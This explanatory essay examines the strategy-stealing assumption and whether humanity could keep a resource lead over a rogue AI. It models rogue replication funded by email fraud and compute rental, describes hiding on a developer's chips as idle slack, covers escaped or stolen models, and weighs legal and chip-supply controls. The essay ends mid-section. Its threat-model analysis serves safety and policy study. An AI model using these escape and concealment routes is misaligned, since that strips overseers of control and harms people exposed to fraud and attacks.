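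The strategy-stealing assumption is that for any plan an unaligned AI has for shaping the long-run future, a group of people of similar size has a matching plan that gains a similar amount of flexible influence, meaning resources that serve many purposes. For example, an AI might want money and computers for something no human cares about, but people could acquire them by the same steps and use them for their own goals.

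The name comes from the theory of board games. In a game such as noughts and crosses, where an extra piece never hurts, the second player can't have a plan that always wins, because the first player could place a piece anywhere and then follow that plan himself. Nobody steals anything in Christiano's version, so "copying" would be a clearer word.

Christiano took the symmetry argument from Jessica Taylor, who had proved a version of it in *Strategies for coalitions in unit-sum games*. In her model, each player chooses an action and receives a share of a prize. The shares always add up to one, and the rules treat all players alike. A coalition with at least (k − 1)/k of the players, where k is a whole number above 1, can secure an expected share of at least (k − 1)/k if it knows how the other players choose their actions. For k = 100, a coalition with 99 per cent of the players can expect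 at least 99 per cent of the prize. To do this, the coalition splits into k − 1 groups, and each group imitates the opposing players, including the probabilities with which they pick their actions.

Small groups keep secrets from spies better than large ones, so a plan that required 99 per cent of the world to share a secret would soon leak. In Taylor's proof, the groups act independently, so each one only has to keep a secret among as many members as the opposing side has.

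The guarantee is weaker for small majorities. A coalition with 66 per cent of the players falls just short of two-thirds, so the theorem guarantees it only half the prize. A commenter noted that in some games such a coalition cannot get more. The shortfall hardly matters for a coalition with 99 per cent of the players.

A majority can also win much more than its proportional share. In another of Taylor's games, everyone names a number from 1 to k, and the players who named the most popular number split the prize. If a majority agrees on a randomly chosen number, an outsider has only a one-in-k chance of naming it. With 1,000 numbers, a coalition of 51 per cent of the players can expect at least 99.9 per cent of the prize. Laws and currencies work a little like this, because they reward people for doing what most others do.

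The theorem assumes that the prize is fixed, every player has the same moves, and the majority knows the other side's plan. The real world may not meet these conditions. Taylor also pointed out that the best action depends on where a player is. A group can't copy "build a power station on this river" if it is nowhere near the river. It would have to copy the method the rogue AI uses to choose a plan for its situation, and she thought it unclear how anyone could work out that method.

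Christiano made this assumption for the sake of argument, as he told the computer engineer Wei Dai in the comments under his post. Dai thought it would be better to call it a goal, since the practical question is whether people can make it true. If they can't, he wrote, it would make more sense to seek a lead large enough to stop any unaligned AI from arising, or to get the world's governments to stop it together.

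### What "equally intelligent" means for AI

In the simplest sense, a rogue AI and an aligned one are equally intelligent if one copy of each does about as well on the same task in the same time. They would be exactly equal at first if the rogue AI were a stolen or escaped copy of a model that aligned institutions also use. A side's total thinking also depends on how many copies it runs and how fast they work. With 99 times the compute, the larger side could run 99 copies for every copy the rogue AI runs, so the argument only requires individual copies to be equally intelligent.

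Two sides that are equally intelligent on average may still differ in ways that matter in a conflict. A model might find faults in software much more easily than it can persuade ten thousand companies to repair them. If both sides have this model, the side that attacks software benefits more from it.

The two sides may also not stay equally intelligent. The developers' next model could be better than the one that escaped, while a rogue AI with enough compute could train a better version of itself. People can't be upgraded like this, so a cartel that wants cleverer accountants has to hire them from the same population as the tax office.

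### Why growth matters more than the starting share

If both sides could use the same plans, their resources would grow at the same rate. Anything that slows the larger side's growth or speeds up the rogue AI's shrinks the lead, which can disappear quickly. Suppose that a rogue AI has 1 per cent of all resources and doubles them every 4 months, while everyone else's double every 12 months. The rogue AI's resources relative to everyone else's then double every 6 months. It would need about 6.6 of these relative doublings to draw level, which would take about 40 months, even though everyone else's resources would have grown tenfold in that time.

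The general formula is

time to parity = log₂(A / R) ÷ (1/d_R − 1/d_A)

where A and R are the starting resources of the aligned side and the rogue, and d_A and d_R are the times they take to double. The table gives the time to parity for several starting shares and pairs of doubling times, with the rogue's first.

| Rogue AI's starting share | 4 months against 12 | 4 months against 6 | 9 months against 12 |
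|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.6 years | 3.2 years | 9.5 years |
| 1% | 3.3 years | 6.6 years | 20 years |
| 0.1% | 5 years | 10 years | 30 years |
| 0.01% | 6.6 years | 13 years | 40 years |

If a rogue AI doubles every 4 months and everyone else doubles every 12, cutting the rogue's starting share from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent delays parity by about 20 months. Keeping its starting share at 1 per cent but shortening everyone else's doubling time to 6 months delays parity by about 40 months.

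These figures are illustrations, and neither rate would stay constant in practice. A small rogue AI could grow quickly by renting or stealing existing computers. Once it had a large part of the world's chips, it would need to build factories and power stations to keep growing, and these would take as long to build as they would for anyone else with the same technology.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, argued in *My response to AI 2027* (2025) that the rest of the world would speed up too. *AI 2027* is a scenario in which the leading AI systems improve rapidly until they have overwhelming economic and destructive power. Buterin objected that the scenario implicitly leaves everyone else's economic and defensive abilities roughly where they were, although even its pessimistic version expects cures for cancer and ageing by 2029. He agreed that many of the defences he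 had in mind would be unrealistic to deploy quickly today, but the scenario's world has more advanced technology. His objection makes it unlikely that everyone else's abilities would stay the same, though they could still grow more slowly than the rogue AI's.

The growth example also leaves out enforcement. An AI that doubles its resources every 4 months adds about 19 per cent a month. It would stop growing if the authorities found and destroyed 16 per cent of its resources every month. Destroying 11 per cent a month would be enough to keep its share of the world's resources constant.

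If the authorities can destroy only a fixed amount of the rogue AI's resources each month, the result depends on how early they start, as in Kleiman's argument about enforcement overload. Suppose the rogue starts with 1 unit of resources, which grow 19% a month, and the authorities can destroy 0.25 units a month. If they act at the start, the rogue gains 0.19 units in the first month and loses 0.25, so it shrinks. If they wait until it has 2 units, it gains 0.38 units in a month and keeps growing, although the authorities are as effective as before.

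### What people need and a rogue AI does not

Christiano listed 11 ways in which the assumption could fail. One is that people need food, clean air and a livable planet, while a rogue AI might not. It could release an engineered disease or ruin harvests, and aligned institutions would gain nothing by copying it, because neither attack would harm software.

Taylor's theorem doesn't cover attacks that destroy resources, because they shrink the total the two sides are competing for. Suppose a rogue AI with 1 unit of resources uses 0.1 of it to destroy 50 of the 99 units that belong to everyone else. Its share rises only from 1 to 1.8 per cent, so by the argument's measure the larger side is still far ahead. But people have lost about half of what they had, and perhaps many lives.

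A rogue AI could gain more by threatening an attack than by carrying it out. If refusing a demand carries a 20 per cent chance of losing everything, then giving up anything less than 20 per cent looks better to a government that expects only one demand, but a government that gives in once should expect more. The rogue AI risks much less because it has little to lose. Criminals have used similar threats, and Escobar's bombings helped to end extradition from Colombia.

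Aligned institutions could respond by weakening the threat. Vaccines, food stocks and filtered air might cut the chance of disaster from 20 per cent to 2, so that only a small demand would be worth meeting. A rogue AI is vulnerable too, since it depends on power stations, chip factories and cables. Until it could maintain these without people, killing everyone would destroy its own support. Christiano's fallback for the worst case was to store people until the conflict ended and then revive them. This might preserve humanity's share of the future, but most people would consider it a loss.

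### Changing what people want

An aligned AI takes its aims from people, so a rogue AI can defeat it by changing what those people want. Manipulating the people in charge might be much easier than beating the AI that works for them. Christiano also thought some values might be easier to argue for than others, which would help any AI that held them. People could protect themselves by limiting who can talk to them, or by having their own AI check what they hear. Limiting contact would cut them off from much of ordinary life, and checking works only if their own AI is reliable.

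Christiano later mentioned another failure that he thought probably belonged on his list. People might hand their resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time. For example, they might let it run their companies because it made more money than the alternatives. If people handed over a tenth of what the larger side owned, the rogue AI's share would rise from 1 per cent to about 11 per cent without any growth. As with a corrupt police officer, the larger side would lose what the smaller side gained.

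### Impatience

People spend most of their income on living expenses, while a rogue AI could reinvest everything. If growth is proportional to the share of income reinvested, a side that reinvests a third of its income grows a third as fast as one that reinvests all of it. This alone would turn a doubling time of 4 months into 12, so two equally able sides could easily end up with the growth rates in the example.

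Christiano answered by counting only the part of people's preferences that concerns the long-term future. Suppose that people who care mainly about the future own 33 of the larger side's 99 units and reinvest everything, as the rogue AI does. The rogue AI's 1 unit is then about 3 per cent of the 34 units competing for the long-term future, and its share stays constant because those people's resources grow at the same rate as its own. Impatience therefore reduces people's share of the long-term future once, but the loss doesn't grow.

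Dai found this "too glib". After more reflection, people might conclude that they should have cared far more about the future, and then even a one-time loss could deprive them of much of its potential value. The answer also treats the patient third as a separate economy, although its members would live under the same governments as everyone else. If voters taxed that group's profits to pay for pensions, its wealth would grow more slowly than the rogue AI's and the loss would get larger every year.

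### Trusting one's own AI

People may not let an aligned AI use the plans that a rogue AI would use. Dai saw a basic tension between respecting what users want in the short term, including their mistakes, and being able to compete in the long run. Some plans are too complex or subtle for people to understand, and an obedient AI would not carry out a plan its users rejected for that reason.

Christiano replied that an owner could tell the AI to make him money and keep him in control of it, or to gather influence he could use later, instead of giving narrow orders such as "start a car company". People would train the AI they deployed to follow the judgement of an even smarter AI, which would know as much as any unaligned AI about which resources were worth having.

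Dai objected that Christiano had earlier described much narrower wishes, such as scheduling an appointment for Tuesday. He thought the vague phrase "short-term preferences" let Christiano mean narrow wishes when arguing that the AI was safe and broad ones when arguing that it was competitive. Christiano answered that the narrow descriptions applied to one stage of training, and that he meant what people would want after thinking it over. Other readers still found the discussion confusing. Whatever the right definition, an AI with a broad order to gather influence is much harder to supervise than one that books appointments.

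Supervision also takes time. If an aligned AI needs a minute for each step and waits an hour for approval after every ten steps, it takes 70 minutes to do what a rogue AI does in 10. The larger side can run more copies, which helps with jobs it can split up but not with jobs where each step depends on the last. If a government reacted to a rogue AI by switching off every AI system it could reach, it might switch off only the ones on its own side.

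### When one success is enough

Steve Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, was much more pessimistic in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* (2022). He argued that good AGIs (artificial general intelligences, roughly AIs that can do most of what people can do) would often fail to stop bad ones because attacking is easier than defending, people would not trust the good AGIs, and defenders would be short of resources. He thought some bad AGIs would have to be prevented from arising at all.

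Byrnes doubted that better cybersecurity, global coordination or a more resilient society would solve these problems. He saw three options that might, though he thought none of them likely. Somebody could forcibly prevent anyone from creating AGI, people could let friendly AGIs defend them without keeping the power to correct those AGIs, or the world could build an enormous defence system after an AGI had caused a catastrophe. The second option is close to Dai's worry about obedience, because people would give up control in order to compete.

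The claim that attack is easier matters most to the argument about shares. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* describes the "many-to-one" problem, in which an attacker needs to find only one weak point. The state with 50 places to guard faced the same problem, but a state can lose one place and take it back the following week. Police fail to prevent crimes every day without endangering the state, because no single burglary or murder can destroy it.

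The argument may not hold for nuclear weapons and engineered diseases. Seth Herd, commenting on the same essay, called nuclear weapons the gun that humanity has pointed at its own head, and recommended Byrnes's discussion of how to defend against them. If one successful attack can ruin everything, a defence that stops 99 attacks in 100 will probably fail within 69 attempts, however large the defender's share of the world's resources.

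Copying the attack is little use to the defender in this case, so the outcome depends on whether a practical defence exists. The essay expresses the hope that AI for defence could shift the balance in the fields that matter most. Nobody has shown this for all of them, though Buterin's objection gives some reason to expect that a world with advanced AI would have much better defences than ours. But vaccines and safer software help only if people deploy them before the attack.

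### When keeping the lead isn't worth the cost

The larger side might also be able to keep its share but reasonably decide not to. Suppose aligned institutions have 99 units of resources, a rogue AI has 1, and they compete for a new prize worth 100, such as a region's mineral deposits. Each side's expected share of the prize equals its share of total spending, as in the contest success function with m = 1. Neither side recovers what it spends, and the rogue AI spends everything it has.

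| Aligned side spends | Aligned side's part of the prize | Aligned side ends with | Rogue AI ends with | Rogue AI's final share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 99 | 99 | 1 | 1% |
| 9 | 90 | 180 | 10 | 5.3% |

Under Christiano's plan, the aligned side spends 99, with 99 groups each copying the rogue AI, and the shares stay the same. The aligned side ends up richest if it spends only 9. It then has nearly twice as much as under Christiano's plan, but the rogue's share grows fivefold. A finance ministry would probably choose to spend 9. Governments that tolerate gangs make a similar choice when they decide that another thousand police officers would cost more than the gang does.

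The rogue AI gains less if effort is more decisive. At m = 2, the aligned side does best by spending about 5.7, and the rogue AI ends with about 1.5 per cent. Nobody knows which value of m would be realistic, so the example shows only that equal ability doesn't guarantee constant shares when the larger side cares about its wealth as well as its lead.

Both sides would do better by agreeing to split the prize 90 to 10 without a contest, because together they would save the 10 units they spent competing. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith expects better technology to make such agreements easier. He worries more about values that agreements cannot satisfy, and imagines a system that, like locusts, wants only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. It would burn nearly a whole galaxy to reach the next one slightly sooner. An AI that wants resources for something else would agree to avoid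 this waste, but the locust-like system would have no reason to.

Carlsmith's other exceptions are closer to ordinary politics. A good agent may refuse to lie or steal, as the law often requires of officials, or reject a plan that would work but cause great suffering. A competitor that never stops to reflect may move faster, including towards things it would regret. He also thinks no single scale ranks competitors, since a shark beats a gorilla in the water but loses on land.

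An audience member at one of his talks asked whether such failures would always favour bad values. Carlsmith conceded that he had chosen locusts because they were the hardest case. A bad system could also have scruples or something fragile to protect, so the rival that actually appears may have no special advantage. But he thinks the assumption may well be false in important ways. His remedy is to stop the most dangerous kinds of system from arising or growing too strong, but this also frightens him because it would require a great deal of control from above.

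### What equally clever criminals can and cannot show

The Sicilian mafia has never come close to matching the Italian state's resources, so a large gap can last even when both sides are equally intelligent. Italy's lead came largely from things that only a widely accepted authority can do, such as deducting tax from wages or asking Brazil to extradite a witness. This resembles Taylor's game, where the prize goes to whoever sides with the majority. Italy didn't keep its lead by copying the mafia, for example by running a protection racket against its customers. The record therefore supports the conclusion that the larger side can stay ahead, but it gives much weaker support to the premise about copying.

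Criminal groups also grow more slowly than the rogue AI in the example. At the rate that Prieto-Curiel's team estimated for 2012 to 2022, Mexico's cartels would double their membership in about 16 or 17 years. An AI that doubles every 4 months grows about 50 times as fast. Cartels have to recruit people, who take years to grow up, expect wages and might one day testify. States have therefore never had to keep a lead over criminals who could multiply within weeks, so we can't tell from their record how they would cope.

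Criminals also do not threaten the things that everyone needs to live. A trafficker breathes the same air as the police and usually has family in the city, so he may want to frighten its residents, but he does not want it to become uninhabitable.

Most criminal groups also don't want to run the country, so they have survived without testing whether they could win. Rebels are a closer comparison, because they are as intelligent as the governments they fight, usually start with far less, and often do want to take over. They have won one in four civil wars over the central government. That figure leaves out rebellions that governments crushed before anyone counted them as wars, so the true rate is lower, perhaps much lower. But it is still high enough that a government facing a capable rebel movement could not rely on its larger budget to win.

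## Compute and copies as the AI counterpart of budget and manpower

For AI, compute serves as both budget and manpower. A police force turns its budget into strength by hiring people, who need months or years of training. With AI this is much faster, because a bought or rented chip can start work as soon as a trained model is loaded onto it.

AI computing power is usually measured in H100-equivalents (H100e), where one H100e is the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. *AI Chip Owners*, a database from the research institute Epoch AI, converts other chips by dividing the number of 8-bit calculations each can do per second by the H100's number. Google's TPUv7 does about 2.3 times as many as the H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100e. These conversions rely on the manufacturers' specifications, and real performance varies with the task.

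The number of AI workers a chip can run depends on the size of the model and how fast it has to run. Suppose, for illustration, that one H100e can run 20 copies at a useful speed. Then 10,000 H100e would provide 200,000 workers, each able to work 168 hours a week. That is more than the 175,000 members that Prieto-Curiel's team estimated for all of Mexico's cartels. If a bigger model needs a whole H100e per copy, the same chips would provide only 10,000 workers. This uncertainty greatly affects how much harm a rogue AI could do, but it matters less when comparing two sides that run the same model, because both get the same number of workers per chip.

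### An early estimate of what a rogue AI could afford

In *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024), METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, examined whether a rogue AI could pay for its own compute. It described AI agents that earn money without human oversight and spend it on compute to run more copies of themselves. Its example of income was business email fraud, in which a criminal poses as a manager or supplier to get an employee to send a payment. METR calculated that 5 per cent of this market would bring in hundreds of millions of dollars a year. It set the threshold for large-scale replication at computing power equivalent to 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips and found no decisive barrier to reaching it.

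The 5 per cent is an assumption. Human fraudsters already compete for this money, and a sudden increase in fraud would make banks and employers more careful. A rogue AI would also need bank accounts in somebody's name. But the argument doesn't depend on email fraud in particular, since a capable AI could combine several kinds of income, including honest freelance work.

METR's staff disagreed about how much the threat from rogue AI mattered, and the organization later gave it lower priority. A good reason for that choice is that a rogue AI with 10,000 chips would have far fewer than the companies that build AI. The best reason against it is that those companies might agree to slow down, and a rogue AI would not be part of the agreement.

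Since 2024, AI agents have attacked real targets outside their developers' control. OpenAI's agents, for example, broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. The world's stock of compute has also grown several times over, so 10,000 H100 equivalents are now a much smaller share of it.

### How much compute the larger side has

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chip companies had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025, roughly three times as many as a year earlier. Probably 12 to 16 million of these were running, because new chips take a few months to install. Epoch's later *Largest AI Data Center* put the world total at 20.2 million on 31 March 2026.

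METR's threshold of 10,000 chips is 0.05 per cent of that total. When METR published its analysis, the stock was under 7 million, so the threshold was about 0.14 per cent. A rogue AI at the threshold would have a twentieth of the 1 per cent that Christiano gave his unaligned AI.

The ratio is probably even wider now. The 96 sites in Epoch AI's *AI Data Centers* have 15.1 gigawatts of power for computing equipment. The four with the most compute average about 1,080 H100e per megawatt, and at that rate all 96 would have about 16 million H100e. Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates that the list covered 46 per cent of the world's installed AI compute in early December 2026, so the world would have about 35 million. This is rough because older sites have less efficient chips and coverage could be anywhere from 30 to 79 per cent. If the total is 35 million, METR's threshold is one 3,500th of the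 world's AI compute.

The table compares the threshold with what the largest companies had at the end of 2025.

| Whose compute | H100e | Multiple of METR's threshold | Share that equals the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| World, all chips sold | 20 million | 2,000 | 0.05% |
| Google, owned | about 5 million | 500 | 0.2% |
| Meta, owned | 2.3 million | 230 | 0.4% |
| OpenAI, used | about 1.7 million | 170 | 0.6% |
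| Anthropic, used | 1 million or more | 100 or more | 1% or less |
| xAI, used | 0.6–0.7 million | 60–70 | about 1.5% |

The compute a company owns can differ from the compute it uses. Google rents out about half of its compute through its cloud business, and Meta uses many of its chips to choose advertisements and posts. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly everything they use. Most of Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* estimates for individual chips could be wrong by about half in either direction. That would matter when comparing Meta with OpenAI, but it hardly affects a ratio in the thousands.

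### What a year of fraud would buy

A rogue AI could rent chips or buy them. OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025, while its fleet grew from about 400,000 H100e to 1.7 million. If the fleet averaged a million over the year, each H100e cost about $16,000 a year, or $1.80 an hour. Rents had risen by about 30 per cent by May 2026, which would bring the annual cost to about $21,000. That price includes electricity and the building.

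At a rounded price of $20,000 per H100e per year, an income of $200 million a year rents 10,000 H100e, which is METR's threshold. But a criminal customer would pay more than OpenAI does. The last column of the table shows the result if a rogue AI loses 30 per cent of its income to money laundering and pays 50 per cent more per H100e.

| Yearly illicit income | H100e at $20,000 a year | Share of 20.2 million | H100e after laundering, at $30,000 a year |
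|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million | 2,500 | 0.01% | 1,200 |
| $200 million | 10,000 | 0.05% | 4,700 |
| $1 billion | 50,000 | 0.25% | 23,000 |
| $12.1 billion (the UN's figure for Mexican groups' drug income) | 605,000 | 3% | 282,000 |

A rogue AI that earned as much as all of Mexico's drug traffickers could rent about as much compute as xAI used at the end of 2025, but it would be hard to do this unnoticed. Supply is tight, and Epoch AI thinks OpenAI and Anthropic are the most likely cause of the rise in rental prices. Few sellers have 600,000 H100-equivalents to spare, and one that did would want to know who the customer was.

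Buying takes longer to pay off. Epoch AI puts the cost of a data centre at $38 billion per gigawatt, of which $26 billion goes on servers and networks and $12 billion on land, buildings and utilities. At Colossus 2, a site in Memphis with 1.1 million H100e on 946 megawatts, that comes to about $32,000 per H100e. At Amazon's site in New Carlisle, Indiana, which uses a different kind of chip, it is about $48,000. Electricity adds little. One H100e at Colossus 2's efficiency needs about 1.1 kilowatts including cooling, which costs roughly $1,000 a year at 10 cents a kilowatt-hour.

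With $200 million a year, a rogue AI could buy about 6,000 H100e in its first year and reach 10,000 after about 20 months. It would then own its chips, so no rental company could cut it off. But it would need people to sign for the land and install the servers. Analysts find large data centres on satellite images by their cooling units, rows of backup generators and electrical substations. A site with 10,000 H100e would need all three, but it would draw only 11 megawatts, and Epoch AI says its list of data centres may be missing many sites under 100 megawatts.

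Governments have struggled to control who gets chips even when they know which countries and companies to watch. The United States, the strongest state in the chip market, restricts exports of advanced chips to China, yet ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China has about 2.8 million H100 equivalents and that smuggling plays a "non-negligible role" in the total. A rogue AI would have no country to receive the shipments, but it would also need far fewer chips.

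### Keeping pace with a growing industry

The world's computing capacity is growing fast enough that a fixed population of rogue copies would matter less each year. Epoch AI finds that the capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the total stock triples every year, as it did in 2025, a rogue AI that stays at 10,000 H100-equivalents would lose two-thirds of its share annually.

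To keep its share it has to triple its compute as well. The compute that a given sum buys has historically grown by about 30 per cent a year, so tripling compute in a year takes about 2.3 times the money. A rogue AI that began with 5 per cent of the email fraud market would need 12 per cent after one year, 27 after two and 61 after three. In the fourth year it would need more than the whole market. It would have to find much larger sources of income, as a gang does when it outgrows its neighbourhood, and those are harder to hide.

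Rapid growth in the world's compute favours the larger side only while the building boom lasts. Spending on AI chips and data centres was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026. Epoch AI doubts that compute at the top companies can keep growing fourfold a year once they have used up the spare capacity, unless AI speeds up the whole economy. If the world's compute grew by only 50 per cent a year, a rogue AI could keep its share by raising its spending about 15 per cent a year.

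The rogue side grows much faster in the fictional *Rogue Replication Timeline*, reaching about 100,000 AIs at large by November 2026 and a million by early 2027, mostly earning money for the people who released them. In the scenario, governments cannot remove them all without closing most data centres, so they target the most harmful first, much as Kleiman recommended to overloaded police. November 2026 has passed with no public report of anything like this, but the date was always the weakest part of the scenario. Its starting point, the open release of a model that can sustain itself, is still possible.

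### How similar the two sides' intelligence is

Chips count equally for states and a rogue AI only if the models running on them are about equally good. A rogue AI could get its model in two main ways: from an open release, or from a developer through escape or theft.

Developers of open-weight models publish the trained parameters, so anyone with enough chips can run a copy and remove its safeguards. In late 2025 Epoch AI estimated that these models were on average about three months behind the best closed ones, which their developers keep on their own servers. The UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, put the gap at four to eight months in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025). The two estimates measure progress differently and predate the models of 2026, so neither gives the present gap precisely. In May 2026 Epoch AI still described open-weight models such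 as DeepSeek's as "not too far behind in quality".

A lead of a few months is small but useful. OpenAI's compute has been growing about fourfold a year, so it grows 1.4-fold in three months and 2.5-fold in eight. A rogue AI with 10,000 H100e, less than a hundredth of OpenAI's compute, would struggle to train a better model. But it could switch to each new open-weight model on the day of its release, so it would stay about as far behind the frontier as open-weight models are, without paying for any of the research.

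Defenders can use the gap if they get the strongest models first. A developer may restrict a new model to certain customers, such as software companies and power grid operators, so they can look for faults in their own systems. Suppose most users take four months to install a repair after a model discovers a fault. If attackers get an equally good model after three months, they have a month in which the fault is known and many machines are still open. If they get it after eight months, most users will have installed the repair four months earlier.

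Restriction also has drawbacks for defenders. A small hospital or town council that isn't on the list has only a weaker model to defend itself against the same attackers. The head start also does little against email fraud, because a software patch can't stop an accountant from trusting the wrong message. And it ends as soon as somebody steals the restricted model or the model escapes.

### A rogue AI on its developer's chips

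All the ratios so far assume that a rogue AI has to pay for its compute, but it might instead stay on the servers of the company running it. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) warns that AI agents working inside a company could set up an unauthorized deployment, for example by writing malware that infiltrates the company's systems and lets dangerous capabilities grow there.

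This would be much easier than fraud in one respect. METR's threshold is 0.6 per cent of the compute that OpenAI used at the end of 2025. According to Epoch AI, large AI data centres typically draw 60 to 80 per cent of their maximum power because of idle time and maintenance, so a missing 0.6 per cent could easily pass for ordinary slack. The rogue copies would be using about $200 million worth of computing a year without having to launder money, and they would have the newest model rather than one from several months ago.

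METR examined rogue deployments inside AI companies in 2026. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*, which discusses the findings, traces a possible motive to training that rewards models for convincing people they have solved a problem.

The margin is smaller if every copy of the company's model has the same fault, including any copies the company uses to check the others. OpenAI used about 10 to 15 per cent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If a rogue AI used all of that compute, which the company might even keep paying for, the rest of the world would have between six and nine times as much, instead of 2,000 times.

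Developers' use of rented chips may make a rogue AI easier to stop. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and get it from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. A second company, with its own engineers, can therefore switch off the machines even if the developer's systems no longer obey the developer. Google and Meta, by contrast, both build the models and own most of the chips. A cloud company can only help if it can tell that something is wrong, and it doesn't normally look into what its customers' programs do.

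### The ratios beside those for Italy

On the same round assumptions as before, if the world divided its compute as Italy divides its public spending, 4 per cent would go to security of every kind and 0.4 per cent to finding rogue AI. The table applies these shares to three cases. The developer case uses 16 million H100e as the world's working total at the end of 2025.

| What counts for the larger side | Italy, per euro of mafia revenue | Rogue AI with 10,000 H100e | Rogue AI with Mexican traffickers' drug income | Rogue AI holding all of OpenAI's compute |
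|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 71 | 2,000 | 32 | 8 |
| All security (4%) | 2.9 | 80 | 1.3 | 0.3 |
| This threat only (0.4%) | 0.3 | 8 | 0.1 | 0.03 |

A rogue AI at METR's threshold would be much weaker on every row against the world than the mafias are against Italy. If it earned as much as Mexican drug traffickers, it would be stronger than the mafias on every row. So the comfortable margin depends on keeping a rogue AI out of a developer's data centres and its income well below that of a large criminal industry.

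The shares for security come from Italy and could be far too high or too low. Little is public about how much compute anyone devotes to finding rogue AI. The table also counts all of the rogue AI's chips as strength, but a rogue AI that rents its chips has to use most of its copies to earn the rent. If nine-tenths of the 10,000 H100e went to earning rent, 1,000 would be left for anything else, and the 8 in the bottom row would become 80. A rogue AI on its developer's chips pays no rent and could use all of them.

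Italy's budget also belongs to one government, which can move officers from traffic duty to a mafia case. The world's compute has many owners. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, owned 71 per cent of it at the end of 2025. Much of the rest is in China or belongs to smaller firms. The five companies compete with one another and have already promised most of their chips to customers. A minister could order Meta to move its chips from choosing advertisements to searching for a rogue AI only if the law allowed it.

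## Whether legal powers, reserves and loyalty carry over to rogue AI

A cartel can buy coca from farmers who are already breaking the law, but a rogue AI needs chips, electricity and network connections from companies that are subject to some government's laws. Legal authority over those companies is probably the state's safest advantage after the amount of compute on its side. The state's reserves and the loyalty of its defenders are much more doubtful advantages.

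### Authority over suppliers

Governments can control AI chips more easily than almost anything else a rogue AI needs. In the law review article *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues explain that inspectors can find and count the chips, that sellers can refuse to supply them, and that few companies make them. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes most of the advanced ones, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML can build.

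O'Keefe and colleagues also discuss building controls into chips so that they would run an AI agent only if a public or private body had certified the agent as law-abiding. Apple already uses the iPhone's hardware to decide which apps people can install. But such controls would not affect chips already sold. If every new chip had them and the world's stock kept tripling each year, uncontrolled chips would fall to a ninth of the total after two years. Those chips would still amount to more than 20 million H100-equivalents, compared with METR's threshold of 10,000 for a rogue AI.

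Since August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to enforce the EU's AI Act against developers that put general-purpose models on the European market. It can demand documents, run its own tests on a model, and require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. A developer that breaks the rules can be fined up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

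These powers would be only partly useful against a rogue AI. The act mostly exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, although a model can escape during testing. It gives the Commission no general power to make a cloud company switch off a customer's machines. A recall does not remove copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

Courts can act against the machines themselves. In 2021 a court in Texas let the FBI delete malicious files that hackers had planted on hundreds of privately owned email servers in the United States, without asking the owners first. The order would not have applied to a server in Brazil. Governments can ask each other for help, as Italy did with Buscetta, but extradition takes months and software can cross a border in minutes.

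Governments can also act against a rogue AI through banks. An AI system isn't a legal person, so it can't open an account or sign a lease in its own name. It has to use people, or companies that people have set up, and investigators know how to trace payments to a front company. The American Mafia's reputation kept it going after Prohibition ended, but an AI that can't pay for its rented chips stops running. Cutting off its money doesn't work if the AI has stolen its computing power or is running unnoticed on its developer's servers.

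O'Keefe and colleagues also suggest letting people cancel a contract if a lawless AI agent talked them into it, and having government AI agents refuse to deal with any agent that cannot prove it follows the law. Both measures would make it harder for a rogue AI to do business, and their effect would grow as more companies adopted the same rule.

Prison can't deter a rogue AI, so legal threats have to target the people who supply it or build it carelessly. O'Keefe and colleagues doubt that penalties after the harm would be enough, because investigators may not detect the offence or be able to prove what caused the harm, and a small company may have too little money to pay. They favour testing AI agents before anyone uses them in high-stakes work.

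### When only one side obeys the law

Police usually need a warrant to enter a house, a limit that burglars ignore. States have long coped with this handicap, but AI could make it worse because software acts much faster than a court. If the number of copies of a rogue AI doubled every day, a three-day wait for a court order would leave eight times as many to remove.

O'Keefe and colleagues propose a further restriction, that AI agents in high-stakes settings, above all in government, should refuse illegal orders even from the officials they serve. They are mainly concerned with the abuse of state power, not the fight against rogue AI. A government staffed by "AI henchmen", their term for agents that obey any order, would lack the human officials who might refuse to take part in a crime.

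One of their examples is a prisoner who needs daily medicine to save his sight. After he insults a guard, the warden forges a doctor's note to stop the medicine. American law lets the prisoner sue a human warden for this. If the warden is an AI agent, the prisoner may have nobody to sue, because the agent isn't a person, the medical staff believed the note, and the state itself may be immune.

Such limits could also weaken a state that is fighting a rogue AI. O'Keefe and colleagues call the possible damage to state capacity perhaps the most significant objection to their proposal, because testing every agent first might slow down governments that need AI quickly. They think careful rules can solve this but concede that the work remains to be done. Their proposal also requires the law to give AI agents duties without the rights of a person. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI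 Framework*, looks for existing legal models of this kind and examines whether the idea is technically feasible.

Much of the handicap comes from slow procedure, which legislators can change before a crisis. They could let a judge authorize removing a rogue AI from every machine in the country with a single order, much as the Texas court did. El Salvador's government gained speed by suspending rights instead, and innocent people went to prison.

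Obeying the law also helps the defenders, because cloud companies and foreign governments are more likely to help a government that does so. O'Keefe and colleagues point out that if most AI agents followed the law too, the state would need to spend less on policing them. It could then concentrate on the few that didn't, as Kleiman recommended for escaping enforcement overload. But O'Keefe and colleagues expect that AI agents will not follow the law by default, since nobody yet knows how to make an AI system reliably obey any set of rules.

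### Dependence on AI companies

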